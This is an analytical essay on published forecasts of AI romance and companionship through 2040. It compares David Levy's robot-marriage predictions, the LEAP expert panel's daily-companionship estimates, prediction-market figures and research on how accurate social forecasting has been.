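Opinion sometimes shifts suddenly, which a constant rate doesn't capture. Between 1991 and 1993, the share of Americans who called gay sex "always wrong" fell by 11 points. In log-odds, that two-year drop equals nearly eight years of change at the same-sex marriage rate. Acceptance can also fall suddenly. The share who find gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable dropped from 71% to 64% between Gallup's 2022 and 2023 polls, reversing more than four years of change at the same rate. It then held at about that level for two more years, so the drop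 was probably not a fluke. A well-publicised death or a campaign by one political party could cause a similar drop in acceptance of AI romance, but the timing can't be predicted from an average of past rates.

AI romance in 2040 may have little in common with what CIP's respondents had in mind in 2025, whereas same-sex marriage was much the same in 2022 as in 1996. According to Pew Research Center (2026), about half of American adults now use chatbots, roughly a quarter use them daily, and overall use has risen substantially since the summer of 2024. The products are changing just as quickly. By 2040, "a romantic relationship with an AI" could mean a companion with a body and fifteen years of shared memories, or a feature that every phone includes and few people take seriously.

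CIP's respondents were already partly judging a future product. The willingness question, as Agnew describes it, was about a more advanced AI, and respondents may have still had that AI in mind when they answered the question about acceptance. Gallup's polling on polygamy gives some idea of how much a question's meaning can matter. The four-point jump when Gallup reworded its description equals almost seven years of change at the same-sex marriage rate in log-odds, though the wording may not account for all of it. With AI romance, a pollster could keep the wording the same and still measure something different by 2040.

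## Published forecasts and how far to trust them

People have been publishing forecasts about artificial partners since at least 2007. Nearly all concern use (how many people will have AI companions) or law (whether a government will recognise marriage to one), so readers have to infer what they imply about acceptance. The forecasts are based on anything from personal conviction to a carefully run panel of experts.

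### Legal marriage to robots by 2050

David Levy, an AI researcher, made the best-known forecast shortly after finishing a doctorate on human–robot relationships. *Mass Movement to Mechanical Mates?* (2007) quotes his prediction that Massachusetts would be the first jurisdiction to legalise marriage with robots, "around 2050". He presumably chose Massachusetts because it was the first state to allow same-sex marriage. He expected sex with robots to seem "geeky" until a magazine like *Cosmo* ran an enthusiastic first-person story, after which many people would try it.

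In a 2008 interview with Choi, *Humans Marrying Robots?*, Levy said of human-robot marriage that he was "totally convinced it's inevitable", conceding only that he might be a few years off. He expected that within 40 or 50 years, everyone of marriageable age would have grown up surrounded by electronics and would find robots fairly normal as partners. He also argued that marriage norms had already changed greatly, since a century earlier anyone who proposed that men should marry men would have been "locked up in the loony bin".

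Levy repeated the forecast at a London conference in December 2016, saying the first marriage would come "before, not after 2050" (IBTimes UK, *Computer says yes*). Adrian Cheok, a professor at City University London, defended it with the same analogy, pointing out that 35 years earlier people had thought same-sex marriage outrageous too (Berenson, 2016, *Humans Marrying Robots?*). Others at the conference disagreed. *Sex and marriage with robots* (Holmes, 2016) quotes Lynne Hall, a computer scientist who saw "lots of benefits" in sex with robots but thought the change Levy described was "not going to happen for a very long time". Emma Yann Zhang, a doctoral student, described a pilot study in which many participants thought humans could be attracted to robots, but most said they would not take one as a lover.

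Levy and Cheok chose their analogies from norms that had changed. Polygamy would also widen marriage, but it remains illegal in every US state. The projection based on how fast acceptance of same-sex marriage grew reaches majority acceptance in 2047, close to Levy's date, but this does not confirm his forecast, because both rely on the same favourable case.

The evidence so far does not support the generational argument. Young Americans grew up with electronics, yet on several measures they judge AI romance more harshly than older Americans do. Levy also expected laws recognising "robot personhood", but Tennessee and Utah have passed laws ruling it out.

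He was more perceptive about attachment. In 2008 he compared falling for a robot to falling for a stranger in a chat room, and said it didn't matter "what's on the other end of the line". Many people have since fallen in love with text chatbots. In 2016 he made one short-term forecast, that the first sex robots would arrive the following year. It is a poor test of his judgement because a manufacturer had already announced that it would start marketing them then.

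### Virtual lovers by 2036

Researchers at Imperial College London predicted that avatar girlfriends and boyfriends would be commonplace in 2036. London & Partners, London's promotional agency, commissioned a poll of 2,088 US adults about this and the researchers' other technology predictions for that year. According to Discover's *Americans Doubt Future Popularity of Virtual Lovers*, 35% thought this one likely, 47% thought it unlikely and 18% were unsure, the highest unsure share for any prediction in the poll.

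The 47% who doubted the prediction were not a majority, although Discover describes them as one. Among people who gave an opinion, 43% expected virtual lovers to become commonplace. Respondents were slightly more sceptical about this than about an AI sitting on a large company's board, which 39% thought likely and 48% unlikely.

The forecast is about use, and it will be hard to judge right or wrong in 2036 because the poll seems not to have defined "avatar girlfriend" or "commonplace". If 2% to 3% of American adults have romantic chats with AI in a six-month period, that is several million people, which some might call commonplace and others rare.

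A later survey of adults under 40 has a similar problem. The Institute for Family Studies reports that one in four thought AI boyfriends and girlfriends could replace real-life romance. Respondents who thought this possible may still have thought it unlikely.

### Daily companionship by 2030 and 2040

The most careful forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel's 339 computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy specialists regularly answer questions about the future of AI. The institute also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments.

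In the panel's third survey, the institute asked what proportion of US adults would "self-report using AI for companionship at least once daily" by the start of 2028, 2031 and 2041. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, published the experts' answers that November:

| By the end of | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Typical expert's own middle range |
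|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 8% to 15% | 7% to 15% |
| 2030 | 15% | 11% to 25% | 10% to 25% |
| 2040 | 30% | 16% to 40% | 15% to 45% |

The last column shows the range that a typical expert thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer. For 2040 it starts at 15%, which is also the median forecast for 2030. A typical expert therefore saw about a one-in-four chance that daily use in 2040 would be no higher than the median forecast for 2030. A tenth of the experts predicted that daily use would exceed 60% by 2040.

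Superforecasters' answers were similar to the experts'. The median member of the public predicted 20% by 2040 and was more certain, with a typical middle range of 15% to 25%.

The experts' median forecasts rise almost in a straight line from a baseline of 6% in July 2025, by 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points a year. No earlier survey had measured how fast daily use was growing. If it was close to zero when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, it had been growing by more than two points a year, so the median expert expected growth to slow a little.

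### The baseline and Pew's figures

The 6% comes from a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. In the same poll, 16% of all adults and 25% of those aged 18 to 29 said they had ever used AI for companionship. AP-NORC did not define companionship, so respondents decided whether their conversations counted.

Pew's February 2026 survey is hard to reconcile with this. It found that only 4% of adults use chatbots for companionship at all, a smaller share than AP-NORC found doing so every day. Use is very unlikely to have fallen that much in seven months. Pew also listed fun and emotional support as purposes, so people could choose those instead, while AP-NORC's respondents may have counted all such use as companionship. AP-NORC also asked about AI in general, so some people may have included voice assistants such as Alexa.

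As Shimabukuro (2026) notes, the Congressional Research Service gave lawmakers Pew's lower figures in August 2026.

Whether the experts are right could depend on which poll is used. Under the institute's rules, a poll qualifies if it measures daily use of AI for "companionship, emotional support, social interaction, or simulated relationships", which is much broader than what the experts were asked about. In Pew's data, at most 14% of adults use AI for companionship or emotional support even occasionally, so the share who do so daily must be lower, probably much lower. A definition as broad as Rainie and Husser's, which counts using a chatbot to amuse oneself, would give a higher figure even if nobody's behaviour changed.

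If several polls qualify, the institute will use the most recent reliable one. If none qualifies, it will survey at least 1,000 adults through an online platform such as Prolific. This fallback guarantees a result but might favour the higher forecasts, because people in opt-in samples may answer carelessly.

### What the experts assumed about stigma

When the institute asked panellists to explain their numbers, many of those with high forecasts cited loneliness, better products, and assistants built into phones, cars and glasses. They expected stigma to decline as AI companionship became part of platforms people already use. Several with low forecasts expected lasting social resistance, and one thought publicised suicides would reduce trust and lead to more regulation. Another thought most people would find AI company unfulfilling and might see relying on it as "a kind of failure".

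These forecasts of use therefore rest on assumptions about acceptance, and panellists disagreed about those assumptions. High use in 2040 would not prove the optimists right about stigma, because use can become widespread while most people still disapprove, as happened with pornography.

The panel came closest to forecasting a backlash when answering a separate question about what would slow the adoption of AI in general. One of the nine barriers listed combined intellectual decline, environmental damage and the mental health effects of replacing human company. The median expert expected only 20% to 25% of the panel to say in 2030 that this had been a significant barrier. This is weak evidence about companions, because a panellist might have been thinking mainly of environmental damage.

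### Later surveys and the panel's record

The Forecasting Research Institute does not seem to have updated its companionship forecast. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the panel's eighth survey as the first to repeat an earlier question, and that question came from the first survey, not the one on companions. Its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the tenth survey, held in June and July 2026, covered health, life expectancy, economic growth, life satisfaction and how much users value AI. The published forecasts therefore predate Pew's 2026 figures, the retirement of GPT-4o and the bankruptcy of Character.AI.

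The panel has already underestimated AI's abilities at least once. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, and a quarter of the experts put the chance below 30%. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to one of these problems, as Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?". One event can't show that the 60% forecast was wrong, but many panellists expected a much longer wait.

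This is only a weak reason to raise the companionship forecast. More capable AI may make better company, but the 2040 figure also depends on whether people want an AI companion and are willing to tell a pollster about it. People who are good at forecasting AI's abilities may not be good at forecasting either of these.

### Forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold

Anyone can register on the forecasting website Metaculus and predict the answers to questions that other users write. MaxR (2021) asked how many customers the most popular romantic AI companion would have before 2025, in *What will be the largest customer base of a single romantic AI*. The median forecast from 83 forecasters was 5.8 million, with the middle half of the distribution between 1.1 and 23.6 million.

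The question resolved as "ambiguous" in February 2025, so no forecast was scored as right or wrong. The page gives no reason, but the difficulty may have been deciding whom to count. A company can count registered, monthly or paying users. Character.AI reportedly had 20 million monthly users, but many were not there for romance. ChatGPT had far more users, only some of them in AI romances. Depending on the definition, the right answer might have been below the median or far above the whole range.

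Another Metaculus question is about when most Americans will personally know someone who has dated an AI. In November 2025, the median forecast from 92 people was October 2032, with a middle range from February 2029 to May 2038. The question measures how visible AI romance will be, which depends on both how many people date AIs and how open they are about it.

Most Americans could come to know someone who has dated an AI without any increase in use, if enough users were open about it. For a rough estimate of how many, suppose everyone knows 100 people well enough to hear about their love lives, and people with AI partners are spread evenly through the population. If a share *q* of adults are open about having dated an AI, the chance of knowing at least one of them is 1 − (1 − q)^100, which reaches 50% when *q* is about 0.7%. If 2% to 3% of adults have AI romances, roughly a quarter to a third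 of them would have to be open about it. Users are probably concentrated among the young and online, so the required share would be higher.

The median date is plausible if contact with AI romance spreads about as fast as contact with gay people did. The share of Americans who had contact with gay people rose from under a quarter to half in roughly ten years.

AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* collects predictions from Metaculus and Manifold, a similar site where people bet play money. As of 26 June 2026, it listed a 36% chance that a country would legalise marriage to an AI or robot. The deadline appears only as "by Jan", but the year is almost certainly 2040, because the list is in date order and this item falls between forecasts for March 2039 and March 2040. The timeline also listed a 68% chance that a companion app would reach 500 million users, with a deadline that is probably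 January 2035.

The forecast of a 36% chance of legal marriage to an AI would come true if just one of nearly two hundred countries allowed it, so the probability can be that high even though few people accept AI romance. A small government might allow it for publicity, which would be little evidence of public opinion in the United States, or even in that country.

The figure is also imprecise. On the same list, the chance of artificial general intelligence is 80% before 2039 but 78% before 2040, which is impossible because anything that happens before 2039 also happens before 2040. The difference is small, but nobody has corrected this obvious inconsistency between two long-range forecasts. Traders on a betting site who think 36% is too high have little reason to correct it, because they might have to wait until 2040 to collect. AI Digest warns that its forecasts have "limited precision".

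### How well social scientists forecast social change

Most of these forecasts are too recent to have a track record, so the best guide to their reliability is how accurate similar forecasts have been. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports two forecasting tournaments on 12 monthly American data series, covering life satisfaction, positive and negative emotion on social media, support for each main party, political polarisation, and several measures of racial and gender bias.

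In a forecasting tournament in May 2020, 86 teams of scientists received 39 months of past data and predicted the next 12 months. In a second tournament that November, 120 teams received 45 months of data and predicted the next six. The organisers compared the teams' forecasts with those from three simple methods: the historical average, a random walk (which starts from the latest value and adds changes like those seen before) and a straight-line trend. In the first tournament, they also compared the teams' forecasts with those of 802 members of the public who had seen the same data.

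In the first tournament, the scientists on average beat all three methods for only one series, explicit bias about gender and careers. In the second, they beat all three for five of the 12 series, although a straight line was clearly better for polarisation. They were more accurate than the public on four series and no better on the other eight. Even compared with the five best forecasts for each series, a straight line had a smaller error about half the time.

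Some teams did better than others:

- Teams that used past data were more accurate than those that relied on theory or intuition alone, whose forecasts were no better than the public's.
- Simple statistical models beat complicated ones, and adding outside factors such as the course of the pandemic did not significantly help.
- Teams did better if a member had published research on the subject or had taken part in forecasting tournaments before.
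- Teams' confidence in their forecasts was unrelated to their accuracy.

These differences were mostly small. Only the simplicity of the model and tournament experience had more than a negligible effect.

The pandemic made the first tournament unusually hard, and many teams had started from the latest values just before those values moved sharply. But forecasts of norms over decades will also face unexpected events. Support for the two parties was among the hardest things to predict, even though it had some of the best polling. If AI romance becomes a partisan issue, its future may be hard to forecast even with good polls.

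These findings give reasons both to doubt and to trust the LEAP forecast. Its experts specialise in AI, economics and policy, not in relationships or public opinion, and they had only one measurement of daily use. But superforecasters, who have the tournament experience that helped in these competitions, gave answers similar to the experts'. The public's narrower range for 2040 does not make its forecast more trustworthy.

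### Forecasts from long series of attitudes

The psychologists Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji had far more data. They used responses from volunteers on the Project Implicit website, who report their attitudes and take a test of how quickly they associate different groups with good or bad words. Slower responses when pairing gay people with good words, for example, suggest an implicit bias against them. In *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes*, an analysis of data from 2007 to 2016, they proposed using such data over time to forecast attitudes.

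The Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) published some of their long-range forecasts. At past rates, the implicit association of men with careers and women with family would take at least 134 years to disappear, and the association of men with science and women with the arts would take 37 years. Charlesworth considered the fall in anti-gay bias the fastest of the changes and a reliable one.

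The early forecasts, made with models fitted to data from 2007 to 2015, accurately predicted attitudes from 2016 to 2020, apart from a temporary rise in some biases around 2016. The researchers then forecast that the long decline in bias would continue.

In *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V*, Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji (2026) analysed 2.5 million new American responses from 2021 to 2024 and found that bias had risen on all seven subjects they studied. The rises were largest for sexuality, transgender people, race and skin tone, at between 10% and 108% on the explicit measures and between 6% and 13% on the implicit ones. The largest percentages make the change seem bigger than it was, because some explicit biases had fallen so close to zero that even a small rise was proportionally large.

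The website's visitors are volunteers, and most are women and college-educated. The researchers weighted the data to keep the mix of people constant over time, but this cannot correct for everything that leads someone to visit such a site. Gallup's polls make the reversal more believable, because acceptance of same-sex relations also fell after 2022 in their samples, which were recruited differently.

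The model had predicted five years of new data correctly before it failed, so a few years of steady change in attitudes toward AI romance would not justify extending the trend to 2040. Younger respondents, whose bias had fallen most before 2020, showed larger increases than older ones afterwards. A forecaster who had counted on young people to continue the trend would have been wrong, and a forecast about AI romance that relies on them could fail in the same way.

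Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that political events and the rhetoric of leaders may explain the reversal, but their data cannot show which events mattered. Their model extended past patterns, so it could not predict a change in the political climate.

Eight-year tests by Strimling and colleagues showed that past trends are still better than nothing for forecasting. The typical error was about five points, which would be tolerable in a forecast for 2034. It would be unwise to expect the same accuracy for 2050, or for an opinion that pollsters have barely begun to measure.

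### Which forecasts can be checked

The table ranks the forecasts that are still open, starting with the easiest to check.

| Forecast | Subject | Deadline | What could make the result unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% chance that a country legalises marriage to an AI or robot | Law | January 2040 | A purely symbolic recognition |
| Levy: legal marriage to robots, in Massachusetts first | Law | About 2050 | "Around" 2050, give or take a few years |
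| LEAP: 15% of US adults use AI daily for companionship, then 30% | Use | End of 2030 and 2040 | Which poll the institute uses |
| Most Americans know someone who has dated an AI | Use and openness | Median October 2032 | What counts as dating |
| 68% chance of a companion app with 500 million users | Use | Probably January 2035 | What counts as a companion app or a user |
| Virtual lovers are commonplace | Use | 2036 | No threshold for "commonplace" |

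The two legal forecasts come first because governments publish their laws, but neither forecast can be proved wrong for many years. LEAP's first deadline is sooner, on 1 January 2028, and polls conducted during 2027 will show whether daily use has reached the predicted 10%.

None of these forecasts predicts acceptance. The closest is a question from YouGov's polls on sex robots, in which about half of Americans expected sex with robots to become a commonly accepted practice within fifty years. This is the public's guess about a different product, and the fifty years end around 2070. Apparently nobody has published a proper forecast of acceptance, which would name a survey question, such as the one CIP asked in 2025, and predict the share of people who will answer "acceptable" in a particular country and year.
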